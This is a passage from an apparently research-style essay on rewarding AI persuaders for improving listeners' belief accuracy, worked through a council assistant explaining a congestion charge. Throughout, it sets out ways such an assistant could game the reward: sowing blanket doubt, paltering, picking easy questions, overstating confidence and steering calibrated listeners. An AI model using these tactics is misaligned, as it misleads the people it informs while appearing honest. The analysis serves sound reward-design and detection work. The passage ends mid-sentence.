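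Now the assistant tells her that a lot of nonsense is going around about the charge and that she should be careful what she believes, without discussing any of the claims. She lowers all ten beliefs to 0.3, and her total error drops to 8 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.7 = 3.8. The assistant earns 1.8 points, although she is no better at telling the true claims from the false ones. It would earn 3.6 by persuading her that all ten claims are false.

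If five claims are true and five are false, her error is 5.0 both before and after the warning, so the assistant gets no reward. In general, lowering every belief by *d* gives a reward of *d* × (number of false claims − number of true claims). If most of the claims are true, that reward is negative, and the assistant can get a positive one by making her more credulous.

People trying to fight misinformation have made others doubt true claims as well as false ones, even though nothing rewarded them for spreading doubt. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested examples of fact-checking, tips for spotting false news, and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States and Poland, almost all of these made false claims less believable, but they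 generally made true claims less believable too. Versions the researchers had redesigned to avoid this did no better. The effects in Hong Kong were too small to distinguish from chance. Those in the United States, the only country with a follow-up survey, had disappeared a week later.

Spreading doubt is also the wrong goal, at least for news. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined the results of 67 articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. They were somewhat better at rejecting false items than at accepting true ones, which suggests there is more to gain from helping people believe true news than from making them warier of false news. A persuader tested only on false claims would never be rewarded for helping people believe true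 ones.

### Discernment

Misinformation researchers have a measure designed for this problem. *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) defines discernment as the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. The resident with ten claims has a discernment of 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 before the warning and 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 after it, whatever the mix of true and false. If the assistant instead raises her average on the true claims to 0.8 and lowers it on the false ones to 0.3, her discernment rises to 0.5.

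If *T* is a person's average belief in the true claims and *F* is her average belief in the false ones, her discernment is *T* − *F*. On a list with equal numbers of true and false claims, her average error is half of 1 − (*T* − *F*), so reducing error is the same as raising discernment. If the list is unbalanced, a designer can get the same effect by averaging the errors on true and false claims separately and giving the two averages equal weight.

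Choosing equal weights for true and false claims means treating belief in a false claim as exactly as bad as disbelief in a true one. Guay and colleagues accept that a researcher might want different weights, for example to give true claims more because people come across them more often, but they ask researchers to state the weights before collecting data. In training, this also stops a developer from adjusting the weights later to make a preferred model score better.

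The list needs a balance of true and false claims within each topic as well as overall. If most of the claims about traffic are false and most of those about bus fares are true, the assistant can learn to make people doubt any claim about traffic and believe any claim about bus fares.

Different changes in belief can also produce the same discernment score. An assistant that lowers belief in false claims by 0.3 and in true ones by 0.1 gains 0.2, as does one that raises belief in true claims by 0.3 and in false ones by 0.1. Guay and colleagues therefore recommend looking at true and false items separately after calculating the overall score. *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* goes further by scoring general distrust and general naivety separately, alongside the ability to tell real news from fake.

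Subtracting averages does not fully remove the effect of general caution, though. In *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke attribute this to the response criterion, which is how plausible something has to seem before a person accepts it. Suppose true claims seem, on average, one standard deviation more plausible to a listener than false ones, and plausibility follows a bell curve of the same width for both. If she sets her criterion halfway between the two averages, she accepts 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones, a difference of 38 points. If she raises it by one standard deviation, she accepts 31% and 7%, and the difference shrinks to 24 points, even though her ability to tell true from false hasn't changed.

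A persuader could do the reverse and gain 14 points of discernment by making a very wary listener more trusting in general. The usual remedy is to use signal detection theory to estimate a person's sensitivity (how far apart true and false claims seem to her) separately from her criterion (how readily she calls any claim true). This requires her answer to each claim, not just the averages, and ten claims are too few to estimate one person's sensitivity well. A developer would probably have to pool many conversations, which makes it harder to tell which conversations deserved the reward.

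The distinction has changed how researchers see some well-known results. Bad News is an online game meant to help people spot fake headlines. *Re-examining the bad news game* found that playing it did not improve Indian participants' ability to tell true headlines from fake ones, which fits most earlier studies. An earlier reanalysis found that players mainly became more cautious about what they accepted.

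A persuader can change more than sensitivity and caution. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* adds myside bias, the tendency to be less sceptical of claims that suit one's own side. In the studies that Pfänder and Altay combined, people were considerably more sceptical of news that went against their politics, but they could tell true news from false about equally well whichever side it favoured. So residents will probably doubt true claims that go against their own view of the charge. The council can allow for this by using equal numbers of true and false claims on each side of the argument.

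### Easy questions and untested beliefs

Balancing the two sides also prevents the cruder trick of choosing only claims whose true answers favour the charge. Such a list would again reward attitude change, even though the assistant could truthfully report that it was making residents' beliefs more accurate.

A balanced list can still be trivial. Suppose the care worker has no idea whether the charge applies on Sundays and puts the probability at 0.5. The assistant can take her to the right answer in one sentence and earn 0.5 points. Helping her see that a fall in traffic often fades after a few years might take ten minutes and move her from 0.3 to 0.5, for 0.2 points. If the assistant can choose what to talk about, it will learn to favor easy facts like the Sunday rule. A developer who can choose the test has a similar incentive, since they can report impressive gains by asking about unfamiliar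 facts that nobody minds being told.

The obvious precaution is to have someone else write the questions and finalize them before the conversation. That person can also weight the questions by how much they matter to the resident's decision. This requires judging what ought to matter to her, but it is still better than letting the ease of each question determine how much it counts.

Beliefs that nobody tests are a harder problem, although measuring beliefs does catch some deception that fact-checking would miss. In an invented conversation from Abdulhai and colleagues, a shop's support agent is selling a laptop without a touchscreen. When asked about the display, the agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel", and the customer comes to believe that the laptop has a touchscreen. The agent says nothing strictly false, but the error still shows up because one of the beliefs tested is about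 the touchscreen.

The agent would have lost nothing if the fact had not been on the list. Abdulhai and colleagues mention a seller who truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms, leading the buyer to assume that it also has many bedrooms. They left such connections between facts out of their experiments because people would struggle to judge reliably whether using them was deceptive. Their results therefore don't show whether the reward stops an agent from misleading people in this way.

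The council's assistant could easily earn full marks for accuracy while misleading a resident. Suppose the test asks only whether traffic fell in five cities in the first year of a congestion charge, and she is wrong about the three where it did. The assistant corrects her on those three but doesn't mention that traffic later came back in two of them, because the test doesn't cover later years. She now answers every question correctly, but she concludes that congestion charges work permanently, which leaves her more wrong than before about the thing she cares about.

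*A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions* (2023) raises the possibility that paltering, or misleading people with selective truths, does more to create false beliefs than statements made with complete disregard for the truth. If so, a reward that suppresses false claims but not paltering might teach the system the more effective way to mislead.

Asking about neighbouring facts would help. Carro and colleagues tried something similar in their debate experiments, where some participants read a debate about one claim and then judged a different claim on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy rose from 51% to 58%. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but a change of that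 size could well be due to chance.

For training, the council could write a large pool of questions and draw a few at random after each conversation, so that the assistant couldn't predict which beliefs would be tested. It could also ask residents to write down what they had concluded and check whether their conclusions were true. Neither method would catch everything a person might wrongly infer, but the more topics the questions cover, the less the assistant can gain by misleading residents about things the questions don't cover.

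### Where the answers come from

All of this requires a correct answer key. Records are the simplest source, and they suit the care worker's question about other cities. A developer can also invent the facts, as Abdulhai and colleagues did when they decided whether their imaginary house had a garage.

Researchers can invent the facts about an imaginary house without causing harm, but not the facts about nutrition. The nutrition task's main description lists the claim that cutting out all carbohydrates boosts energy as false, but the answer key for one sample conversation marks it as true. In that conversation, a nutritionist warns that giving up carbohydrates can cause a short-term loss of energy. The patient stops believing the claim, and Abdulhai and colleagues classify the nutritionist as moderately deceptive. A system trained on that key would learn to give worse advice to get a higher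 honesty score.

Real records are incomplete, so they can't always show whether a belief is true. Wei and colleagues used the Old Bailey case files to count fabrications, but a statement that isn't in the file may still be true. The prosecutor who said that nobody reported a ghost in Hammersmith that night may be right. The file can show that the prosecutor had no basis for saying so, which is a good reason for a penalty, but it can't show whether the juror's belief is true. Traffic records have similar limits. A counter inside the charging zone can show that traffic fell there, but it can't count the cars that moved to streets just outside it.

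Expert consensus covers more questions, including those about causes and mechanisms that no single record can answer. Much research on misinformation relies on it, either directly or through professional fact-checkers. It works well when specialists with different interests and methods have studied a question and agree, but badly when the experts are wrong or the dispute is partly over who counts as an expert.

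*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* illustrates this with an imaginary chatbot in 1543, trained on church texts, whose user asks whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun. The chatbot says no because the Pope says no. Its answer is honest, since it believes the church's view. If the church had also written the answer key, training on belief accuracy would reward the chatbot for talking people out of heliocentrism. Anyone who worked through the astronomical observations and came to the right conclusion would count as mistaken and in need of correction.

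The council's position is a milder version of the church's, because it is proposing the charge and its transport department has the most data and probably the most expertise. If the department writes the answer key alone, the assistant is rewarded for persuading residents of the department's view, even where the department is mistaken or merely hopeful. The council could let opponents of the charge propose claims too, and keep only those that both sides and an outside specialist would mark the same way. This key would be more trustworthy but would cover less, and it would tend to omit the questions that residents argue about. Unless another rule covered those questions, the assistant could say anything about them.

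Later events have the advantage that no authority has to rule on them. Residents, the council and its critics can all check whether traffic in the city falls by 10% within a year of the charge, provided they agree beforehand on how to count it. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* also reports that models trained to forecast events, with rewards based on what happened, became more accurate on questions of that type.

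But training models on one measure of truth-seeking was useless or harmful about half the time when the researchers tested them on a different measure, and only training on forecasts improved forecasting accuracy. The work measured the models' own conclusions, not what they led listeners to believe, so it is only indirect evidence about persuaders. Still, a council that rewards its assistant for accuracy about the past should not assume that the assistant will also give residents sensible expectations about the future.

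A developer may also have to wait a year to reward today's conversation, until the council has either introduced the charge or dropped it. The developer can avoid the delay by training on past forecasts whose outcomes the listener doesn't know, but this tests the assistant on other cities' plans instead of this one. Some forecasts also help to bring about their own outcome. If the assistant convinces enough drivers that the buses will be quicker, the roads may clear, which would make the buses quicker.

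A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether a probability was right. A resident who thought there was a 70% chance that traffic would fall wasn't necessarily wrong if it rose. Under the reward based on absolute error, the assistant gets its best expected score by making her certain that traffic will fall, even if the chance really is 70%.

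## Scoring the probabilities that persuaded people report

Absolute error rewards certainty because it changes in a straight line. Suppose the congestion charge has a 0.7 chance of cutting traffic, and the care worker reports a probability *q* that it will. Her expected error is

0.7 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q = 0.7 − 0.4q,

which keeps shrinking as she becomes more certain. It is 0.42 if she reports 0.7 and 0.30 if she reports 1.

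A proper scoring rule removes this incentive to exaggerate, because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, squares the error instead. If *a* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the loss is (q − a)², and lower is better. For an event with probability *p*, the expected loss is

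p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster can't change the first term. The second is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so only reporting the true probability minimizes the expected loss. If traffic has a 0.7 chance of falling, reporting 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21, and reporting 0.95 has an expected loss of 0.21 + 0.0625 = 0.2725.

Squaring works because the penalty for a miss grows faster as the forecast becomes more extreme. At a report of 0.7, a tiny increase in the report lowers the loss at a rate of 0.6 if traffic falls and raises it at a rate of 1.4 if traffic rises. Weighted by their chances, 0.7 and 0.3, both rates are 0.42, so they cancel, but above 0.7 the expected increase in loss is larger than the expected decrease.

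The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better. Its expected value, p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), is highest at q = p, the only point where its slope, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero. In the example, using natural logarithms, the expected score is −0.61 for reporting 0.7 and −0.93 for reporting 0.95. The two rules differ most at the extremes. If someone gives an event no chance and it happens, their Brier loss is 1 and their logarithmic score is minus infinity.

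To train a persuader, a developer can reward the drop in the listener's loss:

reward = Brier loss before − Brier loss after.

If the care worker starts at 0.5 and the true chance is 0.7, moving her to 0.7 scores 0.04 on average. Moving her to 0.95 scores −0.0225, which is worse than leaving her at 0.5. The assistant's expected score, calculated from its own probability, is therefore highest when she ends up with that same probability.

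An average gain of 0.04 is larger than it looks. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a forecasting benchmark on which members of the public had a Brier loss of 0.121 and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy, had 0.096, a difference of 0.025.

### Calibrated but uninformed

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that an average Brier loss has three parts. The analyst groups forecasts by the probability stated, so that all the 70% forecasts go together, and then

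Brier loss = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution.

Uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the base rate, the share of events that happened. It depends on the events, not the forecaster. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability stated in each group and how often the events in that group happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between how often the events in each group happened and the base rate. It is high when the forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

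Suppose 100 cities introduced a charge and traffic fell in 70 of them, so that uncertainty is 0.21. Fifty of the cities had good buses, and traffic fell in 45 of those. It fell in 25 of the other 50. Three residents, who don't know the results, give these forecasts:

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for every city | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 with good buses, 0.5 without | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
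| 1.0 with good buses, 0.3 without | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.195 |

The resident who exaggerates is badly calibrated but has a lower loss than the one who always states the base rate, because the exaggerator has noticed that buses matter. The resident who states the base rate is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one city from another.

A designer who takes "better calibrated probabilities" literally and rewards only low calibration error therefore picks a target that is easy to game. The assistant can tell every resident that charges work about 70% of the time and refuse to go into details. A proper score removes that incentive, because the assistant scores higher if residents also learn what makes a charge succeed. The score's separate parts are still worth reporting, since the total doesn't show whether people became more knowledgeable or just less sure of themselves.

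### Linguistic calibration

Band, Li and colleagues (2024) worked out the first full version of this target in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They wanted a language model to write paragraphs containing phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance", and judged those phrases by what a reader would conclude from them. They call a model linguistically calibrated for a particular reader if its text leads that reader to make calibrated forecasts.

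They represent the reader as a function *f*. It takes a question *x* and the model's text *z* and returns a probability for each possible answer. If *y* is the correct answer, the reward is

log f(x, z)_y,

the logarithmic score of the probability that the reader gives to the truth. A text that leads the reader to put 0.8 on the correct answer earns −0.22, and one that leads to 0.1 earns −2.30. A model that isn't sure does best by spreading its confidence over the plausible answers. The reward has no "before" term, since the reader is supposed to know nothing until reading the text.

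The training started from trivia questions, each turned into a request for a paragraph on the topic. Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, wrote eight drafts for each request. A stronger model, Claude 2, merged them into one paragraph whose confidence reflected how many of the drafts agreed. Llama 2 7B learned to imitate these merged paragraphs, and reinforcement learning with the reward above then improved it.

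Asking people or even Claude for a forecast at every step would have cost too much, so Band and colleagues trained a surrogate reader to imitate Claude's forecasts. One small model lists the possible answers in the text and another gives each a probability. Because the surrogate rates each answer separately, its probabilities don't have to add up to 1, and a text could have scored well by making every answer look likely. Band and colleagues prevented this by penalizing totals other than 1.

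They compared the result with a version of the same model trained only to be correct. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between readers' confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. On 1,008 questions with human readers, the calibrated model had an accuracy of 60.1% and a calibration error of 0.116, while the other model had a nearly identical accuracy of 59.6% but an error of 0.404. Results with simulated readers were similar. Some of the improvement carried over to science and medical questions that the model had not trained on, but its calibration was still much worse on these, with an error of 0.342 on the medical set.

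The human test is weaker evidence about persuasion than it appears from those figures. Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew and to take each paragraph literally. They also showed readers the correct answer, so that readers could mark whether the paragraph's top answer matched it. Readers were therefore reporting how confident the text sounded, and can't have been reporting their own belief. The comparison model almost never expressed doubt, so readers recorded its confidence as 100%, and its calibration error of 0.404 is the share of its answers that were wrong. Band and colleagues also selected their readers through two qualifying tests and dropped five whose readings later diverged too far from Claude's.

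The test establishes that people could extract usable confidence levels from the model's text. But a real listener arrives with opinions and may not trust the assistant. Suppose the care worker starts at 0.5 and moves only halfway toward any figure she hears. If the assistant says 0.7, she ends at 0.6, and the expected reward is 0.03. If it says 0.9, she ends at 0.7, and the expected reward is the maximum of 0.04. A proper score applied to a sceptical listener thus rewards the assistant for overstating its confidence, because she reaches the right belief only by being misled about how good the evidence is.

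### Scoring the model's own confidence

One remedy is to score both the probability the assistant states and the belief the listener ends up with. Most recent work with proper scores evaluates only the stated probability. It trains models to be honest about their own uncertainty, without involving a listener.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues had a model answer a question and state its confidence *q* in the answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss of *q*. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports *q* = *p*, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This grows with *p*, so the model should give the answer most likely to be right and report that probability as its confidence.

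The logarithmic score would not have worked in that formula, because the model could sometimes earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0. On a set of questions requiring several steps of reasoning, training with the Brier version gave a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for training on correctness alone, and accuracy hardly changed (62.1% against 63.0%).

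*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the Brier loss to the probabilities that a model assigns to each confidence level it could state, from 0 to 100. The model's expected loss is lowest when it puts all the probability on the level closest to its true chance of being right. On the same kind of questions, calibration error fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama model but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for a Qwen model.

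Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, scored a model's predictions of how groups of people would answer. They point out that a 50/50 prediction fits both a population split between two confident camps and one in which everyone is unsure. A council that tracks only the average probability among its residents would miss this difference. If half the residents are certain that traffic will fall and half are certain that it won't, their average Brier loss is 0.5 whatever happens, compared with 0.25 if they all give a probability of 0.5. Each person's probability therefore has to be scored before any averaging.

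When the reward includes both scores, if an assistant gives a probability of 0.9 when it has grounds for only 0.7, its loss on the first score cancels its gain on the second. The assistant can still bring the sceptical care worker closer to 0.7 by showing her the traffic counts and explaining why they apply to her city.

### Trials with human forecasters

Several experiments have measured how AI advice affects people's own probabilities, but none trained the adviser on the results. The largest, *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), gave 991 people six questions about future events and an AI assistant to consult. One assistant was told to follow the habits of superforecasters, and another was told to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had a weaker model that made no predictions.

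Both forecasting assistants improved accuracy by between 24% and 28% compared with the control group. One question had an outsized influence on these figures, and without it the gains were 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the overconfident one. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that the trial didn't isolate the cause. People may have learned something relevant, thought harder, or just copied a number.

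A small pilot by Ming (2026), *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, gives some reason to suspect copying. Participants forecast live questions on Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The 35 who worked without AI had an average Brier loss of 0.147, and the AI models working alone had 0.055. Among those with access to a model, 24 mostly adopted its answers and scored 0.104. Nine argued with the model, built on its replies and scored 0.038, close to the market's 0.035. Another nine used it to confirm a guess they had already made and scored 0.317, worse than the 0.25 they would have had by answering 50% every time.

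Ming sorted people into these groups afterwards, based on how they had worked, so the differences may reflect who they were rather than what they did. But a separate group of 30 used a model set up to ask questions and never give answers. Those who looked like probable copiers in that group scored 0.149, about the same as people with no AI. That model was also weaker, which could account for part of the difference.

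Researchers have to test people without the assistant to find out whether they have learned anything. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) tested 300 novices this way on judging whether pictures of white blood cells showed a type associated with cancer. They first practised with the right answers, then saw the predictions of an image classifier that was right about 94% of the time, and finally judged new cells alone. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. A second saw corrected probabilities, mostly close to 0 or 1, and a third saw only its classifications.

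Only the overcautious display made people better calibrated. Calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041 in that group and stayed about the same in the other two. Novices are right only about 70% of the time but tend to answer as if they were nearly certain, and a display that shows near-certain probabilities gives them no reason to be less confident. Accuracy rose by about three points in all three groups. Those who saw the cautious figures became less confident in general, with no sign that they had become any better at telling which cells were difficult.

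This is an improvement for people who start out overconfident, and a Brier reward would reinforce it. Blanket doubt also raises belief accuracy on a list of mostly false claims, but here the doubt was warranted. The same doubt would worsen the estimates of people who are already hesitant. The experiment also shows another incentive to misstate confidence, because the probabilities that helped learners most were wrong about the classifier. The paper argues that this doesn't justify covert misreporting, and proposes keeping the accurate figure available and labeling any adjusted one as a teaching aid. The test came in the same session as the training, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

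A group's forecasts can also become less diverse when everyone consults the same adviser. This could make their average less accurate, because averaging usually works by cancelling out individual errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes a single AI source that many people consult in private as a new kind of social influence on this process. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for a loss of diversity in their participants' forecasts and found no consistent evidence of it.

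### Steering people who stay calibrated

A listener can be perfectly calibrated and still do what the persuader wants. The standard demonstration is a model that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. In it, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. A judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses an investigation, tells the judge how it works, and must report the result truthfully.

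If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge stays at 0.3 and acquits everyone. A perfect investigation leads to convictions for the guilty 30%. But the prosecutor can do better with a worse investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates a fraction *t* of the innocent. After an incriminating result, the probability of guilt is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7t),

which stays at 0.5 or above as long as *t* is no more than 3/7. At exactly 3/7, the investigation incriminates 60 defendants in every 100, of whom 30 are guilty and 30 innocent. The judge puts each of them at 0.5, convicts, and is right half the time. The other 40 the judge puts at 0, correctly.

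| Investigation | Convictions | Judge's expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.21 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60% | 0.15 |
| Perfect | 30% | 0 |

The judge is calibrated in all three cases, and nobody has lied. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) gives the general condition that the listener's beliefs after the message must average out to the belief before it. Here, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The persuader can distribute the beliefs in any way that meets this condition.

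The same arithmetic could win the council a vote. Suppose the charge will shorten journeys for 30% of residents, and each resident will support it if they think they have at least an even chance of benefiting. An assistant that can work out exactly who benefits could tell those residents, and another 30% who won't benefit, that their chances are even. This would be accurate for the group as a whole, since half of them will benefit, and 60% of residents would then support the charge.

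A pure Brier reward favours full disclosure over this scheme, because full disclosure cuts the loss by 0.21 and the scheme cuts it by only 0.06. A mixed reward can still favour the scheme. Suppose the prosecutor's reward is the conviction rate plus *w* times the reduction in Brier loss. The scheme earns 0.6 + 0.06*w* and full disclosure earns 0.3 + 0.21*w*, so full disclosure earns more only if *w* is greater than 2. Below that, the accuracy term doesn't change what the prosecutor does. A campaign could truthfully advertise that it trains its assistant partly on the accuracy of voters' beliefs, and the assistant could still use the most manipulative scheme available.

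Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, found that a track record can replace the prosecutor's promise to run a particular investigation, which a real persuader could quietly break. In their model, an expert makes forecasts day after day, and the listener follows them as long as past forecasts match what happened. If the penalty for failing that check is large enough, an expert who knows the true probabilities can do as well in the long run as a prosecutor who makes a binding promise.

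They illustrate the check with ten days of rain forecasts. The weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.8, so a truthful forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. A second forecaster gives 60% and 40%, and a third gives 100% and 0%. Only the third fails the check. But their Brier losses over the ten days are 0.16, 0.24 and 0.20, where lower is better, so the third forecaster's predictions are more useful than the second's.

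A forecaster can also profit from blurring its forecasts. In another of Jain and Perchet's examples, a financial platform gains reputation from precise forecasts but loses the time that users would have spent looking for more information. Its best policy may therefore be to withhold some information from them.

A persuader also doesn't need to know the true probabilities beforehand. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns from past data which forecasts serve the sender best. The forecasts must be right on average across all the cases in which the listener takes a given action, so listeners can't gain by systematically swapping one action for another. With a single listener, the sender does as well as one who knew the whole distribution in advance and could choose from the same kinds of forecast.

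Cheng and You trained small language models to persuade simulated listeners in games based on this theory, and the models became much better at it. But the reward depends only on how far the listener's final stance favours the sender, so it doesn't itself keep the listener calibrated.

A developer can look for withheld information by asking the assistant for its best forecast in each case and comparing its Brier loss with the listener's. The prosecutor with a perfect investigation would have a loss of 0, compared with the judge's 0.15. A gap may mean that the assistant steered the listener, or that the listener was distracted or unconvinced, but a gap that is wider on questions where the developer has an interest in the answer would be hard to explain innocently. The comparison fails if the assistant avoids finding out what it would rather not report, as the prosecutor does by choosing a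 poor investigation.

### Getting honest probabilities from people

All these scores assume that people report the probability they believe, but residents have other reasons to pick a number. An opponent of the charge might say 5% as a protest, and someone who liked the assistant might repeat its figure to be polite.

Paying people by a proper scoring rule makes such answers costly. In the blood cell experiment, participants could win a $4 bonus, and their chance of winning was 1 minus their average Brier loss. If the council offered the same bonus for a single forecast, a resident who believed 50% but said 5% would add 0.2025 to her expected loss and give up about 81 cents in expected winnings. Saying 60% would cost her only 4 cents. As with any smooth proper score, the penalty is large for answers far from what a person believes and almost zero for answers close to it.

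The form of payment also affects what people report. Someone who dislikes risk and receives cash in proportion to the score will shade her answer toward 50%, where the payout is the same whatever happens. Using the score to set her chance of winning a fixed prize avoids this, since everyone prefers a higher chance of winning. A single prize for the most accurate forecaster encourages people to give extreme answers and hope to be lucky. Few participants will work out the scoring formula. Those in the blood cell experiment heard only that certainty helps if you are right and hurts badly if you are wrong.

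Paying people can make them report their beliefs sincerely, but it doesn't improve those beliefs. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* cites earlier studies in which neither proper scoring rules nor feedback on outcomes improved people's calibration.

Sincere answers are still noisy. People often round their answers, but rounding to the nearest 10% adds at most 0.0025 to the expected Brier loss, which is small enough to ignore. If a person's answers also vary at random by around 0.1 from moment to moment, that adds 0.01. The noise cancels out of the reward if it is equally large before and after the conversation. But if the conversation merely makes people answer more carefully the second time, the assistant could gain up to 0.01 from that alone, a quarter of its reward for moving the care worker from 0.5 to the true 0.7. A control group that chats about something else for the same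 length of time would show only the part of this gain that comes from answering twice.

The Brier score is safer for people than the logarithmic score, which can penalize rounding much more heavily. A resident who believes 99% and rounds it to 100% risks an infinite logarithmic penalty. Band and colleagues met this problem even with simulated readers, so they treated any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001 in training and didn't use the logarithmic score for evaluation.

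Some people would rather say "likely" than 75%. When scoring biographies, Band and colleagues used a published table to convert such phrases to percentages, with "possible" at 30% and "almost certain" at 95%. They did not establish how closely a model's interpretation of vaguer phrases matches that of any particular group of readers. A council could ask each resident what she means by "likely", or ask for a number instead.

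Calibration also can't be measured from one answer. Estimating how far off one person's probabilities are often takes 100 judgments or more, which is a lot to ask of someone who came to find out about a charge. The council can score each answer with the Brier formula, but it can calculate calibration error and resolution only for residents collectively. Those two results depend on how the analyst groups the answers. Because participants' answers clustered on round numbers, the blood cell researchers set the group boundaries in two ways and averaged the results.

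### Slow and shared outcomes

Ming's questions all had answers within about three months, but the council would have to wait a year or more for its answers. Much of the reward would still depend on luck.

If the assistant moves the care worker from 0.5 to a correct 0.7, its reward is 0.16 if traffic falls and −0.24 if traffic rises, so it has a 30% chance of being penalized for doing what the council wanted. The average reward is 0.04, with a standard deviation of about 0.18, so a developer would need around 84 independent outcomes of this kind before the average was two standard errors above zero. Talking to more residents about the same charge doesn't help, because every conversation is scored against the same traffic figures. If traffic happens to rise, training will push the assistant away from a thousand good conversations at once. The developer needs many different events, such as charges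 in other cities, roadworks, bus timetables and fuel prices, each with its own outcome.

A quicker method is to score people against another forecast instead of the outcome. If a prediction market or a panel of experts puts the chance at *m*, the reward becomes (before − m)² − (after − m)², which can be calculated immediately. When *m* is 0.7, moving the care worker from 0.5 to 0.7 gives a reward of 0.04, whatever the outcome. But the assistant learns to move people toward the market's or panel's forecast even when it is wrong. If *m* is 0.6 and the true chance is 0.7, the assistant gets the highest reward by leaving her at 0.6. The council could train on these forecasts and check their accuracy against the real outcomes as they come in.

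## Testing what people understand after the conversation

A resident who puts the chance of lighter traffic at 70% may have worked it out or copied the figure from the assistant. The Brier score is the same either way. But if the council changes the plan to charge only between 7 and 10 in the morning, a resident who knows how charges reduce traffic can predict that some drivers will wait until 10, while one who copied the figure has to ask again.

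People can therefore hold true and even well-calibrated beliefs about something they don't understand. A designer can test for understanding in three ways:

1. Ask for the mechanism. The care worker writes out, step by step, how a daily charge would change the number of cars on the road. This exposes gaps, but somebody has to mark it, and a good memory for phrases can pass for understanding.
2. Change the case. She predicts what would happen if the council also charged drivers on the ring road. Her answer is quick to mark, though with only a few options she might guess right.
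3. Set a new problem for her to solve without help. Suppose a charge in another town keeps 1,500 drivers out of the centre during charging hours. Of these, 600 take the bus, 400 drive in later and 500 drive around the zone. How many fewer cars enter the centre over the whole day? The answer is 1,100, and she can't get it by remembering a number from the conversation.

### The feeling of understanding

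People are poor judges of how well they understand something, so asking residents to rate their understanding of the charge would be easier than testing it but less reliable. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked participants to rate their understanding of how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, and rated their understanding lower afterwards. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth.

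*Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) warns that hearing even a good explanation can produce a similar illusion. In an experiment by Chromik and colleagues, reported in *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), people who read explanations of an AI system's behaviour felt they understood it but did badly at predicting its decisions in new cases. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that trust in a source makes the problem worse, because people then mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one.

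An AI persuader rewarded for making people feel they understand could do well without teaching them anything, because in the British debating experiments, inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with that feeling as accurate ones.

People can also learn without rating their own knowledge any higher. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test they then took without it, but they rated their own knowledge no higher.

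### Normalized learning gain

Used directly as a reward, learning gain favours people who start out knowing little, because someone who already gets 80% of the questions right can gain only 20 points. Normalized learning gain corrects for this by dividing by the room for improvement:

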